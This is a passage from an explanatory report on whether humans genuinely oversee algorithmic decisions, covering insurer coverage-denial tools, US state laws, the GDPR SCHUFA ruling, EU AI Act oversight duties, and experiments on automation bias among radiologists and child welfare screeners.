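| Managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected days | Internal documents reported by the news site STAT | No court finding |
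| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 | A US Senate investigation | A Senate finding, which does not show who made the decisions |

The 90% figure, often cited as the tool's error rate, is actually the share of appeals that patients won. If patients appealed 0.2% of 10,000 denials, they would file 20 appeals and win 18. That doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials among the rest could be far lower. ProPublica reported a similar pattern in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the federal insurance for older Americans. Patients there appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80% of those appeals, but the other four in five refusals were never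 reviewed on appeal.

The 1% target, which InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* also describes, is more informative about human oversight. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average across patients, an employee could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. An employee under that pressure could spend an hour on each file and still settle on the length of stay the tool had projected.

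UnitedHealth says nobody uses the tool to decide coverage. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a company spokesperson describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need and says coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the plan.

The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the contract claims go ahead because UnitedHealth's own plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), told the company to hand over several kinds of evidence about how people used the tool:

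- documents on whether naviHealth designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records of the staff who recommend how much care patients get
- the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board on nH Predict
- names of the people who decided to issue notices ending coverage, a group that UnitedHealth says runs into the thousands

The company did not have to hand over the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the tool. That seems right for a dispute about who decided, because the code could show how nH Predict arrived at 19 days but not whether an employee could have chosen 30 instead.

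The case is a long way from a verdict. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September moved one expert deadline back by a month and asked both sides to propose new dates for others. The court also allowed the company to add the filed rate defence proposed in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The filed rate doctrine bars lawsuits that would in effect change a price regulators have approved.

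### Laws that require a clinician to decide

In both lawsuits, patients relied on promises in their insurance documents. *California SB 1120* (2024) puts a similar promise into law by allowing only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity.

The patients suing Cigna had already invoked that part in June 2024, three months before the governor signed SB 1120. The new provisions concern the software. As DLA Piper (2024) summarises them, no AI, algorithm or software tool may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and a decision may not rest "solely on a group dataset". Proskauer (2024) adds that a tool may not replace a provider's decision-making. The law took effect on 1 January 2025 and imposes disclosure and audit duties, according to Fenwick's *California’s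 SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

The law covers any software tool, so it applies even if an insurer argues that its system is sorting and not AI. The wording about group datasets would also cover a projection based only on six million other patients, although federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history, but the law sets no minimum time for this. A doctor who opens each file for ten seconds could claim to have considered both.

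Other states word their rules differently. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Since 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making an adverse decision in whole or in part. Washington's SB 5395 prohibits insurers from relying "solely" on AI to deny care and reserves the final decision for a qualified professional, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*.

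A ban on relying "solely" on AI is weak, because an insurer can add a person to the process and say it no longer relies on AI alone. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is stronger but harder to check.

The federal agency that runs Medicare sets the rules for Medicare Advantage. In February 2024, it told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions, but cannot end a patient's care based only on a predicted length of stay. They must first assess the patient's actual condition.

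### The SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law has had the problem with "solely" since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

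Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2018, a token human gesture does not take a decision outside Article 22. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the article by employing a clerk to sign its automated decisions. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. By that standard, the officer reviewing the 8,000-euro loan application in the first section would have to be free to grant it and would have to look at the bank statements.

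The guidelines work best when one organisation produces the score and makes the decision. In Germany, lenders often buy scores from SCHUFA, a private credit agency that estimates how likely people are to pay what they owe. After a lender refused a woman a loan based on information from SCHUFA, she asked the agency to explain her score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

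A court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 7 December 2023. The Court reasoned in three steps:

1. "Decision" in Article 22 has a broad meaning, which can include the calculation of a probability about a person.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated processing, and in particular by profiling, so no person took part in that step.
3. The score significantly affected the woman, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

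The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no rights under Article 22 against either company. The lender could have said that its decision was not solely automated because a loan officer signed it, and SCHUFA, whose processing is fully automated, could have said that it decided nothing. The applicant could not have got an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because that right depends on there being an automated decision, or from the lender, which usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court avoided this gap by looking at when the outcome was settled in practice, which was before the loan officer became involved.

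The ruling makes it hard for a credit agency to know whether its score counts as an automated decision, because that depends on how the lender uses it. The same SCHUFA score can be a decision when a lender follows it closely and only information when a lender weighs it against other evidence. After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers regarded the score as important but not usually decisive on its own. The Court did not define "strongly", so it is unclear whether the score counts as an automated decision if a lender refuses 70% of applicants with low scores.

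The Court did not prohibit credit scoring. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. But an agency whose scores fall under Article 22 must rely on one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards that go with it, regardless of who signs the letter to the applicant.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The GDPR does not apply to American insurance claims, but under the SCHUFA test, the tool's projections would themselves count as decisions if the people who decided coverage drew strongly on them.

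### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the companies that build and use what it classes as high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

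- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The second item is unusual because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. A provider can display a warning about over-reliance, and a bank can teach a course on it, but neither can show that an officer had it in mind when making a given decision. Awareness may not help much either. Some experiments described later in this report test whether overseers correct a system's discrimination.

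Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because a second person who knows that a colleague has confirmed the match has less reason to look closely. EU or national law can waive the rule if it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

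Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the automatic logs that they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, of at least six months. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

A log can meet these requirements without recording any human judgement. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires logs to identify the people who verified the result. It has no equivalent rule for credit scoring, so a bank's logs could record every score but not whether an officer looked at any of them.

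The Act also might not cover a system like PxDx. Its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, and its list of high-risk uses includes the pricing of health insurance but does not clearly include a private insurer's handling of claims. Cigna's argument that its system is simple sorting could therefore succeed under the Act, although it is useless under California's law.

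These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for credit scoring and the other listed uses, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before its date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. Until the duties apply, a refused loan applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling.

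### What records can prove

These cases and laws suggest four tests of whether a person made a decision: how long they spent on it, whether they could depart from the system's output, whether they looked at the case file, and whether they influenced the outcome. Records provide evidence on all four, but better evidence on some than on others.

| Test | Useful records | What they can establish | What they leave open |
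|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Time stamps, batch sizes | That there was too little time to read anything | Whether someone who took ten minutes was thinking about the case |
| Authority to depart | System permissions, targets, pay and disciplinary records | That staff faced a penalty for disagreeing | Whether staff felt free to disagree when no written rule stopped them |
| Access to the case file | Logs of which documents the reviewer opened, and when | That nobody opened the file before signing | Whether the reviewer read and understood it |
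| Influence on the outcome | Override rates, results of tests with seeded errors | That the reviewer almost never changed anything, or caught a known share of errors | What the reviewer would have decided in a particular case without the system |

Review time and file access are the easiest to check, and they work best as evidence against an organisation. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had handled, which helped reporters reconstruct how fast they worked. But once organisations know that investigators look at time stamps, they can make reviewers wait. Locking the screen for 60 seconds would produce a much better log than Cigna's, even if doctors read no more than before.

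Authority is harder to establish because clinicians can face pressure that conflicts with the formal rule. An insurer's policy may allow them to disagree with a projection while their bonuses depend on agreeing with it. An auditor who reads only the policy will miss this pressure, so the evaluation and pay records in the UnitedHealth case matter.

Influence comes closest to what people want from a human decision, but counting overrides, the obvious way to measure it, doesn't show how well a reviewer finds errors. The reviewer in the first section caught 60% of 500 wrong outputs (300) and rejected 4% of 9,500 correct ones (380), for a total of 680 overrides in 10,000 outputs, or 6.8%. Someone who rejected 680 outputs at random would have the same override rate but would catch only about 34 wrong outputs.

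A very low override rate is more informative, because a reviewer cannot have stopped more errors than the number of outputs she overrode. If a doctor overrides the software in 10 of 10,000 cases, and an independent audit finds that the software was wrong in 500, the doctor caught at most 2% of the errors. This calculation can't be done with Cigna's scorecards because, according to former Cigna doctors, they counted denials, so they do not show how often a medical director paid a claim that the software had turned down.

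To test how much a lender in a SCHUFA case relies on the score, an investigator could compare the outcomes of applicants with similar incomes and debts but different scores. If nearly everyone below a certain score is refused regardless of what else is in the file, the lender is probably drawing strongly on the score. A regulator can demand the thousands of decisions needed for this comparison, but an applicant has only her own letter. The patients who dropped out of the Cigna case did not have the right kind of letter either.

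An insurer could test more directly whether its doctors review the denials they sign by planting valid claims among the software's proposed denials. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would miss all the valid claims. None of the laws described here explicitly requires such a test.

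## Doctors shown wrong AI advice

Medical researchers have tested whether doctors notice wrong AI advice, a kind of test that the laws on insurers leave out. They plant wrong suggestions among right ones, or pick cases that a real AI system got wrong, and count how many errors the doctors catch. These experiments are better evidence about professional reviewers than the study of crowdworkers and emissions tables, because the participants make such judgements for a living.

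### Mammograms with planted ratings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image was shown with a rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had written themselves. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

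| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

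Even when the suggested rating was correct, radiologists chose a different one for 18% to 20% of images (middle column). Across the 40 test images, the suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. Very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time and inexperienced ones about 62%, so review by an inexperienced radiologist made the results worse. At these rates, such a reviewer would improve on the system only if the system were wrong at least about half the time.

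Some of those disagreements were probably harmless. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later simulation with trainee radiologists, groups BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 together as benign because mistaking one for the other doesn't change the patient's treatment.

The experiment also had no condition without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were hard to read, the radiologists might have misjudged some of them without AI. Doctors also defer to wrong advice from people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases.

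### Cancers the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers' work with and without a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the system's marks on the images. The researchers had deliberately included 28 cases the system got wrong: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy cases it had marked as suspicious.

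On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the 14 healthy cases when working alone and 39% with AI. This may be because the system showed every mark that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a low score could reassure a reader already worried about that spot. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's images on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on those images without AI, compared with two when they had its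 help.

The AI round always came second, so familiarity with the cases may have helped the readers dismiss false alarms. Familiarity is much less likely to explain the fall in sensitivity, since a cancer should be easier to find on a second look.

Experience seems to protect doctors better against false alarms than against missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. These percentages are based on only 30 ratings per group, but the contrast with the British readers makes sense. A doctor can check a mark by looking at one spot, whereas finding an unmarked cancer requires her to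 search the whole image as if the AI were not there.

### Doctors who give the AI too little weight

Deference does not seem to be the whole problem, because doctors who deferred to an accurate AI system should still do better on average. In an experiment reported in *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023), professional radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimate of how likely each disease was. The AI predictions did not improve their performance on average.

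The researchers traced this to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the evidence. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, which *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later study of how people use AI advice, calls automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

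Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of a disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then reports a high probability, which it does eight times as often for patients with the disease as for patients without it. If the AI has picked up something she did not see, she should multiply her odds by eight, giving 8 to 4, or a 67% chance.

But perhaps the AI responded mainly to the faint shadow that had already made her suspicious. Her 20% estimate would then already account for most of the AI's evidence. Given what she has seen, the AI's report might be only twice as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, so the right odds are 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

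Now suppose she makes both mistakes. She treats every AI report as new evidence that should multiply the odds by eight, but gives it half that weight, so she multiplies the odds by the square root of eight, about 2.8. She arrives at 41% in both situations.

| What the AI responded to | Correct chance of disease | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Something she had not seen | 67% | 41% |
| Mostly the shadow she had already seen | 33% | 41% |

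If the hospital treats patients above 50%, she wrongly leaves the first patient untreated. She also leaves the second untreated, but at a threshold of 40% she would treat him needlessly. Telling her to trust the AI more would bring her closer to the right answer for the first patient but further from it for the second. She needs a way to tell when the AI's advice is good.

This also makes the result easier to reconcile with the mammography experiments. Doctors can follow AI too readily in one setting and give it too little weight in another. Dratsch and colleagues offered a finished rating that a tired or unsure radiologist could adopt, while Agarwal and colleagues offered a probability that radiologists had to combine with their own estimate.

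Giving doctors access to a language model has had similarly disappointing results. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation.

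### Trained doctors and planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

One response is to teach doctors how these systems fail. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

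Doctors who received only unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The gap for the top-choice diagnosis alone was about 18 points. These figures are averages across all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the whole loss occurred in those three, the wrong advice lowered the reasoning score in those cases by an average of about 28 points.

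Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The average therefore includes doctors who may never have read the planted errors, and the effect was probably larger for those who did.

As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the training course, so the trial cannot show how untrained doctors would have done, and it is not evidence that training is useless. The trial also had no group without AI. The 14-point difference is therefore between doctors given good advice and doctors given flawed advice, and it does not show whether flawed advice made doctors do worse than they would have done alone. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did find that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

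### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The most favourable evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden. Unlike the experiments above, it followed real patients and used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every examination. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography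 screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
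| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists supported by AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the result met that standard.

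Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and that the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

### Why dividing the work can succeed

A radiologist in Dratsch's experiment had to decide whether the AI's answer was right. In Sweden, the AI's score mainly determined how much human attention an examination received. If the score was too low, a radiologist still read the woman's images, but a second one did not. In the selective review described in the first section, by contrast, nobody looks at the outputs in which the system is confident.

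Second readers find more cancers per reading among the examinations with the highest scores, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and 50 of the 80 are among the 700 examinations with the highest scores. The first reader finds 70% of cancers in both groups, and a second reader finds 60% of those the first one missed. Among the 700 high-scoring examinations, the second reader finds 9 more cancers, or one for every 78 readings. Among the other 9,300, the second reader finds 5 or 6 more, or one for every 1,700 readings, approximately. A clinic short of radiologists would first give up second readings of the lower-scoring examinations.

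Removing second readers accounts for the saved work, but it cannot have helped find the 76 additional cancers. That gain must come mostly from the information the AI gave the remaining radiologists. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots on the images. Hernström and colleagues wanted the risk scores to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more watchful when cancer was likely and less inclined to recall healthy women when it was not.

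The Swedish radiologists did take advice from the AI, but under better conditions than those in the experiments. A mark on an image is easy to check. The marks were also hidden at first, and radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of reading a case. They were also willing to disagree with the AI. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in that group.

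None of this rules out automation bias in the trial. The AI could have helped radiologists find many cancers they would have overlooked while making them complacent enough to miss a few that it had scored too low, and the total found would still have risen. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, against 40 in the comparison group. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but hard-to-see cancers are where one would look for automation bias.

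The result also depends on the quality of the risk score, because a worse one would put more cancers in the group with a single reader. The 16 radiologists in the trial were mostly experienced, all used the same software, and worked in a programme that recalls few women by international standards. A bank could copy the arrangement by having one officer read every loan file and a second read the riskiest, but it would first need a score that separates risky files from safe ones.

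### Ways to raise the detection rate

Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that radiologists form their own reading before seeing the AI output, calling this the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on somebody else's answer. Two screening studies partly followed this principle. In MASAI, radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start, but its marks were hidden until the end of the reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement performed better than conventional reading.

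Neither study isolates the effect of deciding first, because both also added the AI's information. A doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may also defend it, which would make automation neglect worse. ScreenTrustCAD handles this sensibly by sending disagreements to other people instead of asking the first reader to reconsider alone. Deciding first also saves the doctor no time on a case, since she must complete her own reading before looking at the AI's. An organisation also needs software that stores the first judgement before showing the AI output, or a hurried doctor will look at the output first and fill in her "own" view afterwards.

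**Showing uncertainty.** Dratsch suggested in a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) article that systems could display the probability of each output. The best evidence for a similar approach comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 doctors with AI training. They diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

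The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. I expect most of the benefit to come from the light, since only the light shows a doctor which cases to look at again. The researchers calculated the light from the ratings of three language models of different families, which avoids relying on a system's confidence in its own mistakes. But these models may easily detect an error planted in another model's advice and may still share the mistakes that a model makes naturally. The light would then be green when it should be red.

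Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists who received probabilities still gave them the wrong weight, which is evidence against expecting much from numbers alone. Pesapane adds that it is easy to mistake a score for a probability, but an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

Explanations should help reviewers who can check them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several explanation formats in radiology cases. Doctors who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. Neither the standard answer nor the list clearly changed accuracy compared with no AI help. Step-by-step reasoning gives a doctor several claims to check against the image, and finding one false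 claim can expose a wrong conclusion.

However, that study measured accuracy over all cases, and an explanation can raise the average while making wrong answers more persuasive. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations produced after the prediction and do not reproduce how the system reached it. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. For images, the explanation is often a heat map of the regions that influenced the AI. Pesapane warns that such a map does not show why those regions mattered and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation is therefore most useful if it points to something the reviewer can verify without the AI, such as a lab result in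 the patient's file.

The experiments with planted advice show that planted errors can be used to measure how often reviewers catch wrong advice, but none tested whether planting errors regularly improves detection. It might, because reviewers who know that some suggestions are false have a reason to keep looking, and prompt feedback would show them which kinds of error they miss. Most of the radiologists in the MASAI trial read more than 5,000 examinations a year. If 1% of 5,000 examinations carried a planted error, a radiologist would see 50 a year, enough to estimate a detection rate of 60% to within about 14 percentage points either way.

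Seeding false suggestions has risks too. If a clinic attached one to a current patient's images, someone might act on it before the clinic withdrew it, so old images with known outcomes would be safer. Seeding may also make reviewers suspicious and lead them to reject correct suggestions more often, so the clinic needs to count those rejections too. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often doctors override the AI and periodically testing them without it, but says both still need trials.

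### Laboratory error rates and rare errors

Critics fairly object that these experiments included too many errors. The advice was wrong for 30% of the test images in Dratsch's experiment, half of the cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, and 28 of Taib's 60 cases. Sánchez considers these rates far higher than those of systems in clinical use, and concludes that the reading experiments show that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but not how much harm it does in practice.

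The AI's error rate greatly affects the total harm. If 30% of 10,000 suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study would leave about 1,635 errors uncorrected. At the same detection rate, they would leave 109 if 2% of the suggestions were wrong.

But the detection rate may fall when errors are rare. In an experiment full of errors, an alert participant soon has reason to be suspicious. If an AI system missed one cancer in every 1,000 examinations, a radiologist reading 5,000 a year would see about five such cases, scattered among thousands in which trusting the AI was harmless. If this rarity halved the detection rate, she would leave about 155 of the 200 wrong suggestions uncorrected. The critics are right that the total would still be far lower than in the laboratory, but she would catch less than a quarter of the errors.

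Cancer is also much more common in these test sets. It was present in 40 of Taib's 60 cases, compared with about 8 in every 1,000 women in MASAI. Readers who expect cancer look harder for it, which is the effect the MASAI researchers tried to exploit. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied this problem using a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer. Experiments may also bias readers in the opposite direction, since participants know that no patient will suffer if they are careless.

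In hospital data, doctors disagreed with AI less over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI system to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have checked less carefully while the number of scans each read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it is a crude measure of whether radiologists catch a rare error.

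Doctors also varied widely around the average. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed greatly, at least one group trusted the AI too much or too little. Adding deliberate errors to the AI's output would show which group was closer to the right level of trust.

Long use of AI may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs. Sánchez discusses a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study had no comparison group, so other changes over those months could explain the fall. If the effect is real, a doctor's detection rate in her first month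 with an AI system will overstate what she can do later.

Some systems in clinical use make more errors than those in the experiments. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could tell that many alerts were wrong, but they saw them one patient at a time, and the model gave no sign of which patients without an alert had sepsis.

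## Officials and managers using risk scores

A radiologist who doubts an AI system's mark can look again at the image. Officials and managers who use risk scores have less to check against, because a risk score estimates something that has not happened yet, such as whether a child will come to harm or a borrower will repay. A family with a score of 19 out of 20 may turn out to be safe, and that alone doesn't make the score wrong. Mistakes are therefore harder to define and notice than in radiology.

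### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect, where call screeners decide which calls social workers should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave the screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses county records, including those on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health, to predict whether the authorities will remove each child from home and whether someone will call about the child again. The tool displays only the highest of these predictions, as a score from 1 to 20. If any child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener who doesn't want an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

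Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool's live database queries sometimes returned zero when the records contained another value, so a parent with three earlier child welfare cases could appear to have none. Other scores were off because information had changed since the call, such as who the suspected abuser was. Most displayed scores were still correct or close, but enough were wrong to create a natural experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the score that the tool should have displayed for each call and compared it with what the screeners did. The study excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate.

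The screeners did use the tool. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after August 2016, but the mix changed. Among calls whose correct score put them in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But screeners didn't follow wrong scores as they followed right ones:

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
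| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Screeners investigated the most dangerous calls about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. The extra investigations were also worthwhile. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

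The result is weaker for scores that were too high. Screeners overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, but they must also have overridden nearly a third of the correct ones, unless mistaken labels were very common. Some of those overrides were probably sensible, because the tool measures only risk, and a screener may know, for example, that a colleague visited the family last week. But because the two rates are so close, the 43% figure is weak evidence that screeners can spot a mistaken label.

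It helped that the screeners had heard the caller's account, which the tool doesn't use, and could open the county's database, where the records that the tool was treating as zero were still correct. They had also all learned to judge calls without a score. The tool didn't explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records.

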